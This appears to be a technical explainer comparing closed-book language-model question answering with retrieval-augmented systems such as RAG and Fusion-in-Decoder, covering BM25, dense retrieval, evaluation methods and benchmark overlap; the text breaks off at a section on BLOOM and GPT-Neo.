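# When Retrieving Text Beats Answering from Memory: Closed-Book Language Models and Retrieve-Then-Read Systems

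## Answering from memory and answering from retrieved text

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words by training on a very large body of text. The network retains many facts from training, so a model can often answer a factual question without being given any other text. Researchers call this closed-book answering, and they call the facts a model can produce this way its parametric memory, after the parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. In a retrieve-then-read system, a search component first finds passages relevant to the question, and the model answers with those passages in its prompt. Chatbots that search the web before replying work this way.

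Retrieving text may not always beat answering from memory, because large models remember a great deal and a search can return the wrong page. Since 2020, researchers have compared the two approaches many times to find out for which questions, models and search methods retrieval works better, and why.

### One question, two routes

*Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) is a test set built from real, anonymised Google queries. For each query, an annotator looked at a Wikipedia page from the top five search results and marked the paragraph that answers it and, where one exists, a short answer. For example, several people asked "what color was john wilkes booth's hair", and the short answer is "jet-black".

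In closed-book answering, the prompt contains little besides the question. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Factual Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models with Retrieval Augmentation*, told their open models to answer "with a very short phrase", gave examples of the kind of answer they wanted (a year, a date, a name) and added the question. Other researchers put a few solved questions first. The model then computes the probability of each possible next fragment of text, writes one, and repeats, without looking anything up. Its answer depends on its weights, and it writes "brown" as fluently as "jet-black" if the weights favour "brown".

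In retrieve-then-read, someone chooses a corpus, the collection of texts to search, and splits it into passages long before any question is asked. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) split the English Wikipedia of December 2018 into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words, each with its article's title in front. When a question arrives, a retriever scores the passages against it and returns the k highest-scoring ones, called the top-k. Ren and colleagues used ten. The program pastes these passages into the prompt above the question, and a second model, the reader, produces the answer. In Ren and colleagues' notation, closed-book answering is a = f(p, q), where f is the model, p the instructions and q the question. Retrieve-then-read is a = f(p, q, L), where L is the list of retrieved passages. The model f can be the same in both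 cases, so the two methods can be compared fairly.

### What training keeps and what an index keeps

*How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) compares closed-book answering to an exam for which the student must memorise everything beforehand, and retrieval to an open-book exam. The comparison is a little generous to the model, because a student studies for the exam, while pretraining (the long first stage of training, on general text) isn't aimed at answering questions. T5, the Google model tested in the paper, learned by restoring words cut out of text, such as a sentence about Franklin Roosevelt's birth. Training adjusts the weights to make the missing words more probable. The weights store a fact only to the extent that it helps with this task, and a detail such as Booth's hair colour, which appears in a few sentences among billions, helps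 very little.

Roberts and colleagues acknowledged that the training objective doesn't guarantee that a model will learn any particular fact, and that nobody can explicitly update or remove a fact after training. They also noted that T5 made up realistic-looking answers when it was unsure.

An index, the searchable store of passages, holds the text itself. The sentence about Booth's hair is stored word for word whether it occurs once in the corpus or a thousand times, and an engineer can correct a fact by replacing the passage. The difference is clearest for facts that changed after a model's training ended. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 of these in *Retrieved but Not Read*, such as football transfers, new chief executives and revised drug labels. GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, answered 23.3% of the open questions correctly without search and 91.8%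 with a fixed set of search results. This is close to the most favourable case for retrieval, because the questions were chosen so that the model's memory would be out of date. It is less clear which method does better on facts that have not changed, such as the one about Booth's hair.

### Ranking by keywords: BM25

The stored sentence is useless if the retriever ranks it five-thousandth. The standard keyword method, BM25, scores a passage by the query words it contains. Lù (2024), in *BM25S*, sets out the version that Lucene, a widely used open-source search library, computes:

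$$\text{score}(Q,D)=\sum_{t\in Q}\text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,D)}{f(t,D)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|D|}{L_{avg}}\right)}$$

$$\text{IDF}(t)=\ln\left(1+\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}\right)$$

Q is the query, D is a passage, and t runs over the words of the query. f(t, D) is the number of times t occurs in D. |D| is the length of the passage in words, and L<sub>avg</sub> is the average passage length in the corpus. N is the number of passages in the corpus, and n<sub>t</sub> is the number that contain t.

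IDF, or inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. The constant k<sub>1</sub> controls how quickly repeated occurrences of a word stop adding to a passage's score. With k<sub>1</sub> at 1.2 and a passage of average length, a word adds 45% of its IDF if it occurs once, 71% if it occurs three times and 89% if it occurs ten times, but the share never reaches 100%. The constant b, between 0 and 1, sets how heavily the formula penalises long passages, which contain more words of every kind simply because they are long. At b = 0, length makes no difference. Common settings are k<sub>1</sub> between 1.2 and 2 and b = 0.75.

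A worked example makes this less abstract. Cut the question down to three words, *booth*, *hair* and *color*, and take two invented passages:

- Passage A (8 words): "Booth, a slender actor, had thick black hair."
- Passage B (16 words): "Hair color comes from pigment, and hair color can change as hair turns grey with age."

Suppose they belong to a toy corpus of 1,000 passages with an average length of 8 words, where *booth* occurs in 4 passages, *hair* in 50 and *color* in 100. The three IDFs are 5.40, 2.99 and 2.30. Let k<sub>1</sub> = 1.2 and b = 0.75.

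Passage A has average length, so the bracket in the formula equals 1 and each word that occurs once contributes 1/(1 + 1.2) = 0.4545 of its IDF. The passage contains *booth* and *hair* but not *color*, so its score is 0.4545 × (5.40 + 2.99) = 3.81.

Passage B is twice the average length, so the bracket is 1 − 0.75 + 0.75 × 2 = 1.75, and k<sub>1</sub> times that is 2.1. *Hair* occurs three times and contributes 3/(3 + 2.1) × 2.99 = 1.76. *Color* occurs twice and contributes 2/(2 + 2.1) × 2.30 = 1.12. The total is 2.88.

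So A beats B, despite having two matching words to B's five, because one of its two is the rare name. Without the IDF weights, B would win 1.08 to 0.91. If A were lengthened to 16 words without adding another query word, its score would drop to 2.71, just below B's. Matching also depends on spelling, so a passage that mentioned Booth's hair "colour" would score nothing for that word.

Textbooks and papers print slightly different versions of the BM25 formula, but the choice seldom matters much. One common form, which *Improving BM25 Code Retrieval Under Fixed Generic Tokenization* (2026) uses, has an extra factor of k<sub>1</sub> + 1 in the numerator. This multiplies every score equally, so it doesn't change the ranking. Lù tested five variants with k<sub>1</sub> = 1.2 and b = 0.75 on a standard collection of search tests, and their average ranking quality ranged from 39.5 to 39.9 out of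 100.

### Ranking by vectors: dense retrieval

BM25 matches words without regard to their meaning. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*, when the passage with the answer calls Sauron a "villain". A keyword system will struggle to find the passage because the words that matter do not match.

A dense retriever compares vectors, that is, lists of numbers, in place of words. Karpukhin and colleagues used two neural networks, E<sub>Q</sub> for questions and E<sub>P</sub> for passages, each of which turns a text into a vector of 768 numbers. The score is the inner product of the two:

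$$\text{sim}(q,p)=E_Q(q)^{\top}E_P(p)=\sum_{i=1}^{768}E_Q(q)_i\,E_P(p)_i$$

The formula multiplies each number in one vector by the number in the same position in the other, then adds up the products. Training on questions paired with the passages that answer them pushes matching pairs towards high scores, so "bad guy" and "villain" can end up close together although they share almost no letters. The formula is this simple so that the passage vectors do not depend on the question. A computer can then work out all 21 million in advance and encode only the question when somebody asks it.

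### Scoring the answer and scoring the search

*TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) appears in these comparisons as often as Natural Questions. It contains about 95,000 questions with answers, gathered from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. The people who wrote the questions already knew the answers and tended to include several clues. One question asks which acclaimed 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War (*The Guns of Navarone*).

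Both datasets originally came with evidence documents. *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (2019) used "open" versions, in which the system has to find evidence in a large corpus. Karpukhin and colleagues used the same versions, with 3,610 test questions from Natural Questions and 11,313 from TriviaQA.

The usual way to mark an answer is exact match. A program lowercases the answer and the listed answers, strips out articles, punctuation and extra spaces, and checks for an identical string. For the question about Booth, "Jet-black." passes and "black" fails. Roberts and colleagues checked 150 of T5's answers to Natural Questions that exact match had marked wrong. They found 93 truly wrong, 20 right but phrased differently, 20 right but missing from the annotators' list, and 17 impossible to mark without knowing which date or article the question had in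 mind. Exact match probably underrates a model that writes from memory more than a reader that can copy the wording of a passage. Judged accuracy avoids much of this problem by having a person, or nowadays usually another language model, decide whether the answer means the same as the reference, though the judge can err.

Recall@k measures the retriever on its own. In most question-answering work, it is the share of questions for which at least one of the top k passages contains the answer. If "jet-black" occurs anywhere in the top ten passages retrieved for the Booth question, that question counts as a hit at k = 10. When a test set labels the relevant documents, recall@k is instead the share of those documents that appear in the top k.

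The first version is a bit lenient, since a passage can contain the answer string without supporting the answer. For example, a sentence that calls *The Guns of Navarone* a 1961 war film by J. Lee Thompson contains the answer to the Dodecanese question but would not help anyone answer it. Joshi and colleagues checked documents they had kept because the answer string occurred in them, and found that the documents supported the answer for 79.7% of questions with Wikipedia documents and 75.4% of questions with web documents.

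A gold passage is one known to contain the evidence. In a test called oracle retrieval, an experimenter skips the retriever and gives gold passages directly to the reader. No real system can do this, because it requires knowing the answer beforehand. The test is still useful because the retriever can't have caused any errors that remain.

### Finding the evidence and using it

The accuracy of the whole system then splits into two parts. Let R be the share of questions for which the retriever finds the evidence, u the reader's accuracy on those questions, and m its accuracy on the rest. Then

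$$\text{accuracy}=R\,u+(1-R)\,m$$

and retrieval beats memory when this exceeds c, the model's closed-book accuracy. A good retriever raises R and does nothing for u. The term people tend to forget is m. It would be natural to assume that a reader with useless passages falls back on its memory, so that m equals c and retrieval can never hurt.

Ren and colleagues measured nearly all of this on 500 sampled questions from Natural Questions. The models they tested date from 2023 and early 2024, so the scores are outdated, but few experiments are as complete. Model scores are exact-match percentages.

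| Passages in the prompt | Recall@10 | GPT-4 | LLaMA2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (closed-book) | – | 34.6 | 16.6 |
| Top ten from BM25 | 54.8 | 34.2 | 23.0 |
| Top ten from a dense retriever | 80.5 | 43.6 | 33.4 |
| Passages that contain the answer | – | 53.6 | 48.6 |
| Closely related passages without the answer | – | 21.6 | 9.4 |

GPT-4 gained nothing from BM25, although BM25 retrieved the answer to more than half of the questions. The last row largely explains this. Given passages that were on topic but lacked the answer, GPT-4 scored thirteen points lower than it did from memory, even though the prompt allowed it to use what it knew. Ten random Wikipedia passages did almost no harm (34.4%), so the damage comes from text that looks relevant.

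With the table's values of 53.6 for u and 21.6 for m, the formula predicts 47.4% for GPT-4 with the dense retriever and 39.1% with BM25. The real figures are four to five points lower, probably because the oracle test filled the prompt with passages that contained the answer, while a real top ten mixes a few of those with similar passages that don't. So u depends on the other passages retrieved as well as on the reader.

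In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) sorted questions by whether a model could answer them unaided, then supplied a passage that contained the answer string. With the passage, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, correctly answered 14.6% of the questions it had previously missed and only 58.4% of those it had previously got right. Pandey concludes that models of this size are limited much more by how well they use the text than by whether they find it.

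That looks too strong. LLaMA2 7B is no larger, and its accuracy in the table nearly triples with gold passages. Pandey used a version of Qwen compressed to 4 bits per weight, guaranteed only that the answer string was present, and scored by exact match; looser scoring raises the 14.6% to about 21%. Pandey also sorted questions by a single closed-book run, so chance variation on a question the model barely got right counts as harm from retrieval. The direction of the effect is believable, but its size probably owes a good deal to the set-up.

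Stronger models also fail at this step, but in a different way. A search agent, a model that issues its own searches and decides which results to open, can have the right page in its search results and never open it. In August 2026, Walters and colleagues asked Luna whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. It ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and said yes, although Enrique Lores had taken over five months earlier.

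To see whether such errors came from reading the page or from finding it, they gave Google's gemma-4-31b 50 outdated claims about sport. When the model had to pick the page from a list of search results, it endorsed the outdated claim 14 times, each time without opening a page. With the same Wikipedia page pasted into the prompt, it endorsed none. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b endorsed 11 of 47 outdated claims when it had to pick the page and 1 of 50 when the page was in the prompt. The much smaller qwen3-8b improved only from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49.

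Walters and colleagues also measured how strongly each layer of the models favoured the old football club or the new one. In the cases qwen3-8b got wrong, some upper layers favoured the new club, but the last few favoured the old one. The prompts in that test stated the old club as a fact, so the page contradicted a false sentence in the prompt as well as the model's memory.

R is harder to raise for questions that need several pieces of evidence, because missing one piece can leave the rest insufficient. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) found that on realistic questions of this kind, giving the model the full text often worked better than giving it only the retrieved parts, which suggests that retrieval missed some of the needed evidence.

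All four quantities vary, and they don't all depend on the same factors. R depends on the retriever and on how the question is worded. u and m depend mostly on the reader and on the other text retrieved with the evidence. c depends on the model's size and on how often the fact appeared in its training text. A retriever that improves a weak model's accuracy can leave a strong model's accuracy unchanged, as BM25 did with GPT-4.

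## Fusion-in-Decoder against closed-book T5 and GPT-3

Between February and July 2020, four papers measured how well language models answer questions from memory or with retrieved text. Two tested closed-book answering, one with Google's T5 and the other with OpenAI's GPT-3. The other two, largely from Facebook AI Research, tested the retrieve-then-read systems RAG and Fusion-in-Decoder. All four reported exact match on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, but those scores alone don't settle which approach is better. The systems are now obsolete, but the comparison is still instructive because later researchers checked it in two ways. One check made retrieval's lead look larger, and the other made much of it disappear.

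### Answering from the weights

Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned T5 on the questions and answers in each dataset's training set, with only the question as input. They used four model sizes, from 220 million to 11 billion parameters. Exact match rose with size, from 23.8% to 42.3% on TriviaQA but only from 25.9% to 32.6% on Natural Questions.

They then trained the largest model for another 100,000 steps to fill in names and dates hidden in Wikipedia sentences, a method called salient span masking. This raised its score to 34.8% on Natural Questions and 51.0% on TriviaQA. Hiding randomly chosen words in the same sentences brought no significant improvement, so the gain came from the choice of words to hide. The articles were probably not new to the model, since its original training text already included a good deal of Wikipedia.

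Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, without any fine-tuning. The prompt contained either the question alone (zero-shot) or the question after as many as 64 solved examples (few-shot). GPT-3 scored 14.6% zero-shot and 29.9% few-shot on Natural Questions, and 64.3% and 71.2% on TriviaQA. On Natural Questions it did worse than a T5 model one-sixteenth its size, and a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, close to T5 in size, scored 21.0%. Fine-tuning on about 79,000 questions probably explains much of T5's advantage.

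### RAG: one passage at a time

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced RAG, whose name has since become the usual label for retrieve-then-read in general. Its retriever is the dense one that Karpukhin and colleagues built. Its reader is BART-large, a 406-million-parameter model that, like T5, learned by repairing damaged text. The reader takes the question together with a single passage and works out how probable an answer is. It repeats this for every retrieved passage, and the system adds up the results:

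$$p(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{z\in\text{top-}k}p_\eta(z\mid x)\;p_\theta(y\mid x,z)$$

Here x is the question, y the answer and z a passage. The first factor is the weight the retriever gives the passage, and the second is the probability the reader assigns to the answer after reading it. Suppose the retriever gives one passage a weight of 0.6 and another 0.4, and the reader assigns "jet-black" a probability of 0.1 after the first and 0.9 after the second. The answer's probability is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42.

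Training adjusts the reader and the question encoder together, so the system learns to give more weight to passages that make the right answer more likely. The passage vectors stay fixed, and an engineer can replace them with another set. To show this, Lewis, Perez and colleagues listed 82 world leaders who had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked RAG who held each office. With a 2016 Wikipedia index, it named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with a 2018 index, it named 68% of the 2018 leaders correctly. With the wrong year's index, it named 12% or less correctly.

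They also measured RAG's accuracy when retrieval fails, which is close to the quantity m of the previous section. On Natural Questions, RAG correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. An extractive reader, which can only copy text from a passage, would score zero on these questions. Some of RAG's correct answers presumably come from BART's memory, and some may come from passages that hint at the answer without stating it.

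### Fusion-in-Decoder: separate encoding, joint decoding

RAG's reader processes each passage separately, so it can average over passages but can't easily combine a clue from one with a clue from another. A second version of RAG can switch passages between words, but it scored about the same. *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering* (Izacard and Grave, 2020) introduced a simple way around this limitation, called Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD).

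FiD uses T5, which has two halves. The encoder turns an input text into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or a fragment of a word). The decoder then writes the answer one token at a time and consults those vectors as it goes. The consulting works by attention, an operation that computes how relevant each vector is to the current step and takes a weighted mixture of them. FiD answers a question as follows:

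1. The dense retriever returns 100 Wikipedia passages of 100 words each.
2. A program joins the question to every passage, with labels that mark the question, the article's title and the passage text, and cuts each result to 250 tokens.
3. The encoder processes each of the 100 texts on its own, without access to the other 99.
4. The program concatenates the 100 lists of vectors into a single list, which can run to 25,000 vectors.
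5. The decoder writes the answer, and for each token it attends to the whole list.

*Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024) gives the whole procedure in one line:

$$a=D\big([E(\tilde p_1);\,\dots;\,E(\tilde p_n)]\big)$$

E is the encoder, D is the decoder, and p̃<sub>i</sub> is the i-th passage with the question and title attached. The encoder's input doesn't include a passage's rank, so FiD gives the same answer regardless of passage order.

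The saving comes from step 3. An encoder's attention compares every token in a text with every other token, so a text of L tokens needs about L² comparisons. Encoding n passages separately takes about n × L² comparisons, while encoding them as one long text would take about (n × L)², or n² × L². With 100 passages of 250 tokens, that is 6.25 million comparisons instead of 625 million. Doubling the number of passages doubles the comparisons if they are encoded separately and quadruples them if they are encoded together. The decoder's comparisons with the passages also grow in proportion to n, but there are relatively few of them because answers are only a few tokens long.

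Because Fusion-in-Decoder encodes each passage separately, its encoder cannot use one passage to interpret another. *FiE* (Kedia, Zaidi and Lee, 2022) lets the encoder pass information between passages. It beat the best previous score on Natural Questions by 2.5 points with a quarter of the parameters, which suggests that the strict separation had hurt performance.

With computation kept manageable, Izacard and Grave could test how many passages are worth reading. Going from 10 to 100 improved accuracy by 3.5% on Natural Questions and 6% on TriviaQA with the smaller of their two models. Most extractive readers had peaked at 10 to 20 passages. A longer list is more likely to include the evidence, which raises R, but it also brings in more text that only looks relevant. In Ren and colleagues' experiment, such text lowered GPT-4's score below its closed-book level.

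FiD seems to have avoided this because it was trained on similarly noisy passages. A version trained with five passages and tested with 100 scored 37.8% on development questions from Natural Questions, against 46.5% for a version trained with 100. Another 1,000 training steps with 100 passages raised the first version's score to 45.0%. So a reader trained only on short lists handles long ones badly, but it can quickly learn to ignore useless passages.

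### The scores

The table gives exact-match percentages from each paper's own results. The last four rows are the retrieval systems.

| System | Parameters | Natural Questions | TriviaQA, open test set | TriviaQA, Wikipedia test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Large | 770 million | 28.5 | 28.7 | 35.9 |
| T5-11B | 11 billion | 32.6 | 42.3 | 50.1 |
| T5-11B, salient span masking | 11 billion | 34.8 | 51.0 | 60.5 |
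| GPT-3, zero-shot | 175 billion | 14.6 | – | 64.3 |
| GPT-3, few-shot | 175 billion | 29.9 | – | 71.2 |
| RAG | 626 million | 44.5 | 56.8 | 68.0 |
| FiD base | 220 million | 48.2 | 65.0 | 77.1 |
| FiD large | 770 million | 51.4 | 67.6 | 80.1 |
| FiD large with BM25 | 770 million | 44.1 | – | – |

The RAG, GPT-3 and FiD papers all quote 36.6% on Natural Questions for the best T5, presumably from an earlier draft. The final version of Roberts and colleagues' paper gives 34.8% for that model and 35.2% for a related one.

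TriviaQA needs two columns because researchers used two test sets, the open set of 11,313 questions and the official Wikipedia set, whose answers stay hidden on a server. Every system with a score in both columns does seven to thirteen points better on the Wikipedia set, which Lewis, Perez and colleagues attribute to its questions being easier to answer from Wikipedia. GPT-3's 71.2% is from the Wikipedia set, so comparing it with FiD's 67.6% on the open set would wrongly suggest that GPT-3 did better.

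When the GPT-3 and RAG papers appeared in May 2020, GPT-3 beat RAG, then the best retrieval system, by three points on TriviaQA without looking anything up. RAG led by almost fifteen points on Natural Questions. In July, even the smaller FiD model overtook GPT-3 on TriviaQA, scoring 77.1%. It also beat RAG on every test despite having a smaller reader and much the same retriever, so the gain probably came from reading more passages and reading them jointly.

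The parameter column somewhat understates the size of the retrieval systems. RAG's figure includes the retriever's two encoders, at 110 million parameters each, but FiD's doesn't, and neither figure includes the index. The 21 million passage vectors hold about 15.3 billion numbers, more than T5-11B has weights, and Brown and colleagues counted them as parameters when describing RAG. The vectors took about 100 GB of memory in RAG's first implementation, or 36 GB compressed. The BM25 row gives a fairer comparison because keyword search needs no vectors. Izacard and Grave estimated that this version of FiD, including the Wikipedia text, takes roughly as much memory as T5-11B, and it scored more than seven points higher.

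### Why GPT-3 did better on TriviaQA

Scoring is part of the explanation. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, found that TriviaQA accepts an average of 13.7 answers per question and Natural Questions only 1.2. For the painter of *Nude Descending a Staircase*, TriviaQA accepts "Duchamp", "Marcel du Champ" and his pseudonym "R. Mutt". Natural Questions usually accepts one string, so a model that words a correct answer differently scores zero. GPT-3's results fit this explanation. Solved examples, which show a model what form of answer to give, doubled its score on Natural Questions but added only seven points on TriviaQA.

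Brown and colleagues had another explanation, that Natural Questions asks for very fine-grained facts from Wikipedia, which may have been at the limit of what GPT-3 could hold. Results from DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher give this some support. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports that Gopher scored slightly below GPT-3 on Natural Questions despite its size (20.1% against 23.0% with one solved example). Gopher's developers suspected this was because GPT-3's training mixture had drawn 50% more examples from Wikipedia. They also found that Gopher tended to add extra information and that the marking missed many of its correct answers, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

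The choice of corpus also helped retrieval. The Natural Questions annotators took their answers from Wikipedia pages, and RAG and FiD searched Wikipedia, so the answer was nearly always in the index. That was less certain for the trivia questions, because their writers could draw on anything they knew.

Another possible explanation for GPT-3's scores is that it saw the questions during training, since trivia websites are on the open web and most of its training text came from there. Brown and colleagues checked for this by searching the training corpus for any run of ten words from a TriviaQA question. They found a match for 1,390 of 7,993 development questions. GPT-3 scored 70.8% on those and 71.3% on the rest, so verbatim copying doesn't explain its TriviaQA score. On Natural Questions, where they searched for runs of eleven words, only 52 of 3,610 questions had a match. The check would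 miss reworded questions, though, and trivia questions often circulate in several wordings.

### Repeated questions

For fine-tuned models, it matters a great deal whether a test question rewords a training question. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel measured how often this happens by sampling 1,000 test questions from each dataset and having annotators compare each one with up to 50 training questions that had similar answers. They found a paraphrase in the training set for 32.5% of the test questions in Natural Questions and 33.6% in TriviaQA. Most differed by only a word or two, such as "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" in the test set and "who does max voice in a goofy movie" in the training set. Answers overlap more often, with 63.6% of the test answers in Natural Questions and 71.7% of those in TriviaQA also occurring in the training set.

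They then split the test set into repeated questions, new questions whose answers appear in the training set, and new questions with new answers. Exact-match scores on Natural Questions differ greatly across the three groups.

| System | All questions | Repeated question | New question, familiar answer | New question, new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD large | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| RAG | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
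| T5-11B, salient span masking | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART-large, closed-book | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Nearest training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

T5 beats FiD by six points on questions repeated from the training data. When neither the question nor its answer appears in the training data, FiD's score is nearly four times T5's. Weighting each group by its share of the test set, repeated questions account for about 25 of T5's 36.6 points and about 23 of FiD's 51.4. T5 gets roughly 15% of the other two-thirds of the test right.

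The program in the last row has no reader. It finds the training question most similar to the test question and returns that question's answer, and it slightly outscores a fine-tuned closed-book BART. BART seems to have mostly learned the training set. *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) also found weaknesses in BART, which had trouble both remembering details and answering from what it remembered.

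The questions in the last column have new answers, which probably makes them harder in themselves, because common answers such as countries and famous people tend to appear in the training set. FiD also loses more than half its accuracy between the repeated questions and the entirely new ones. T5 had trained on the development questions too, so a few of its "new" questions may not have been new, but that would only make its 9.4% too high.

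Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel did not test GPT-3. Its prompt contained at most 64 training questions, so it could gain little from the overlap between training and test questions. In that respect, its 29.9% is a better measure of closed-book knowledge than T5's 36.6%, and GPT-3 may well have been more accurate than T5 on questions that were new to both.

### Marking the answers by hand

The other check weakened the case for retrieval. Roberts and colleagues checked 150 rejected T5 answers by hand and estimated that T5's true score on Natural Questions was 57.8%, excluding unanswerable questions. But they did not check a retrieval system's answers in the same way.

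In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues drew 301 questions at random from the Natural Questions test set and collected 1,490 different answers from twelve systems. Two of the researchers judged each answer without knowing which system had given it, and could use a search engine. A third person settled the 202 disagreements. The closed-book model was InstructGPT (text-davinci-003), a descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions.

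| System | Exact match | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, zero-shot | 12.6 | 71.4 |
| InstructGPT, few-shot | 33.9 | 75.8 |
| FiD base | 47.8 | 64.8 |
| FiD with an improved retriever | 50.8 | 73.1 |

Every system scored higher, but the closed-book model, InstructGPT, gained far more than the others, and with solved examples it moved from well behind to first place. FiD had trained on tens of thousands of the dataset's own answers and could copy wording from Wikipedia, so it had picked up the annotators' habits. InstructGPT had at most 64 examples, and with none it tended to reply in long statements, which almost never match a listed answer exactly.

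The judges accepted 493 answers that exact match had rejected. Half of these were paraphrases of a listed answer. Another 21% answered questions with many possible answers, and 15% were more or less specific than the listed answer, such as "1960" where the list has "July 4, 1960". For 14%, the question was ambiguous or the listed answer was wrong. For instance, the dataset lists "K'iche", a Maya people, as the largest ethnic group in Mexico, but the right answer is Mestizos.

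InstructGPT's first place is uncertain because its lead, 75.8% to 73.1%, is only eight of the 301 questions. The judges also marked long answers only on the part that answered the question, so false details elsewhere in a reply did not lower InstructGPT's score. Its eleven-point lead over plain FiD is more reliable. InstructGPT also came first on 444 older questions, scoring 92% by human judgement. The retrieval systems could search the original collection of late-1990s news articles for these questions, but none had trained on questions of that kind.

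A larger study, *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), found a different result. It judged each system's answers to 3,020 questions from Natural Questions and 1,938 from TriviaQA. FiD, this time in its large version, scored 68.9% on Natural Questions and 81.5% on TriviaQA, while the same text-davinci-003, given only the question, scored 65.5% and 78.4%. With this many questions, FiD's lead of about three points on both is unlikely to be chance.

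FiD's size explains part of the disagreement, and the difference in grading probably explains more. Kamalloo and colleagues accepted any answer they could confirm, while Wang and colleagues graded answers against the dataset's reference answers. For example, the reference answer for where the greasers live in *The Outsiders* is "Tulsa, Oklahoma". Text-davinci-003 replied that they live in a poor part of town called the East Side, and the judges marked it wrong. A judge who could use a search engine and didn't have to follow the reference might well have accepted it.

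### What remains of FiD's lead

In 2020, FiD large led few-shot GPT-3 by more than 21 points on Natural Questions, measured by exact match. When answers are marked by hand, FiD either leads InstructGPT slightly or trails it, depending on the study. InstructGPT is only a stand-in for the GPT-3 of 2020, and its extra training may have improved it, but its exact-match score of 33.9% is close enough to the original's 29.9% to suggest that most of the change came from the marking.

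In tests by Wang and colleagues in April 2023, GPT-4 correctly answered 78.8% of Natural Questions and 90.2% of TriviaQA from memory, about ten and nine points more than FiD large, respectively. Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot with web search, scored 79.9% and 89.6%, so searching seems to have added almost nothing on these two datasets for a model of that class.

FiD keeps more of its lead over T5-11B when answers are marked by hand. Roberts and colleagues estimated 57.8% for T5, not far below the 64.8% that Kamalloo and colleagues found for the smaller FiD, although the samples and judges differed. But much of T5's score came from questions repeated from the training data. On entirely new questions FiD led by 25 points, and better marking would probably not close a gap that large, since T5 had learned the same short style of answer. Neither study sorted hand-marked answers by overlap with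 the training data, so the exact size of the remaining lead is unknown.

The comparison at equal size is the most reliable. FiD large and T5-Large are the same 770-million-parameter network, and both learned to give short answers from the same training questions, so exact-match scoring should not favor either one much. FiD large, which reads retrieved Wikipedia passages, scores 51.4% on Natural Questions, while T5-Large, which answers from memory, scores 28.5%. Questions repeated between the training and test sets, if anything, help the closed-book model. To gain those 23 points, FiD reads up to 25,000 tokens per question, while T5 reads about a dozen. Atlas, FiD's successor, kept the same kind of reader and has the same reading load.

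## Accuracy and the number of documents about a fact: BLOOM and GPT-Neo

The scores for T5 and FiD are averages over thousands of questions, so they can't show why a closed-book model answers one question correctly and misses another. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) estimated how many training documents were relevant to each question in Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and checked whether models were more accurate when there were more. Other researchers have used stand-ins for this count, such as views of an entity's Wikipedia page. Kandpal and colleagues could count directly because the developers of their two main model families, BLOOM and GPT-Neo, had published the training data.

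### Counting the documents

To find which documents mention a fact, Kandpal and colleagues used an entity linker. This program finds names in a text and gives each person, place or thing a unique identifier, so that "Dante" and "Dante Alighieri" count as one person. They ran it over 2.1 terabytes of text, which took about three weeks on 128 processor cores. They also ran it on the questions and answers. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", it finds Dante in the question and Florence in the answer, and every document that mentions both counts as relevant. They discarded questions with no relevant documents, assuming that the linker had probably made a mistake.

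The definition is crude, since a document can mention Dante and Florence without stating that he was born there. To find out how often this happens, Kandpal and colleagues took 300 TriviaQA questions and read one randomly chosen relevant document for each. They found that 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some related information, so they put the method's precision at about 60%. Counting only the first group, ten "relevant" documents probably include three or four that give the answer.

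Simpler counts, of documents that mention only the question's entity or only the answer's, predicted accuracy much less well. Li (2026) suggests a reason in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. A famous bridge's name appears in thousands of documents, but few of them give the year it opened. For entities with Wikipedia articles in at least 16 languages, the models Li tested got 73% of names right on average but only 47% of founding and opening years. So models seem to need documents that mention the fact itself, not just the entity.

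### Accuracy by document count

BLOOM is a family of multilingual models with 560 million to 176 billion parameters, and GPT-Neo is a family of mostly English models with 125 million to 20 billion. Kandpal and colleagues gave each model four solved examples and a question, then scored the answers by exact match.

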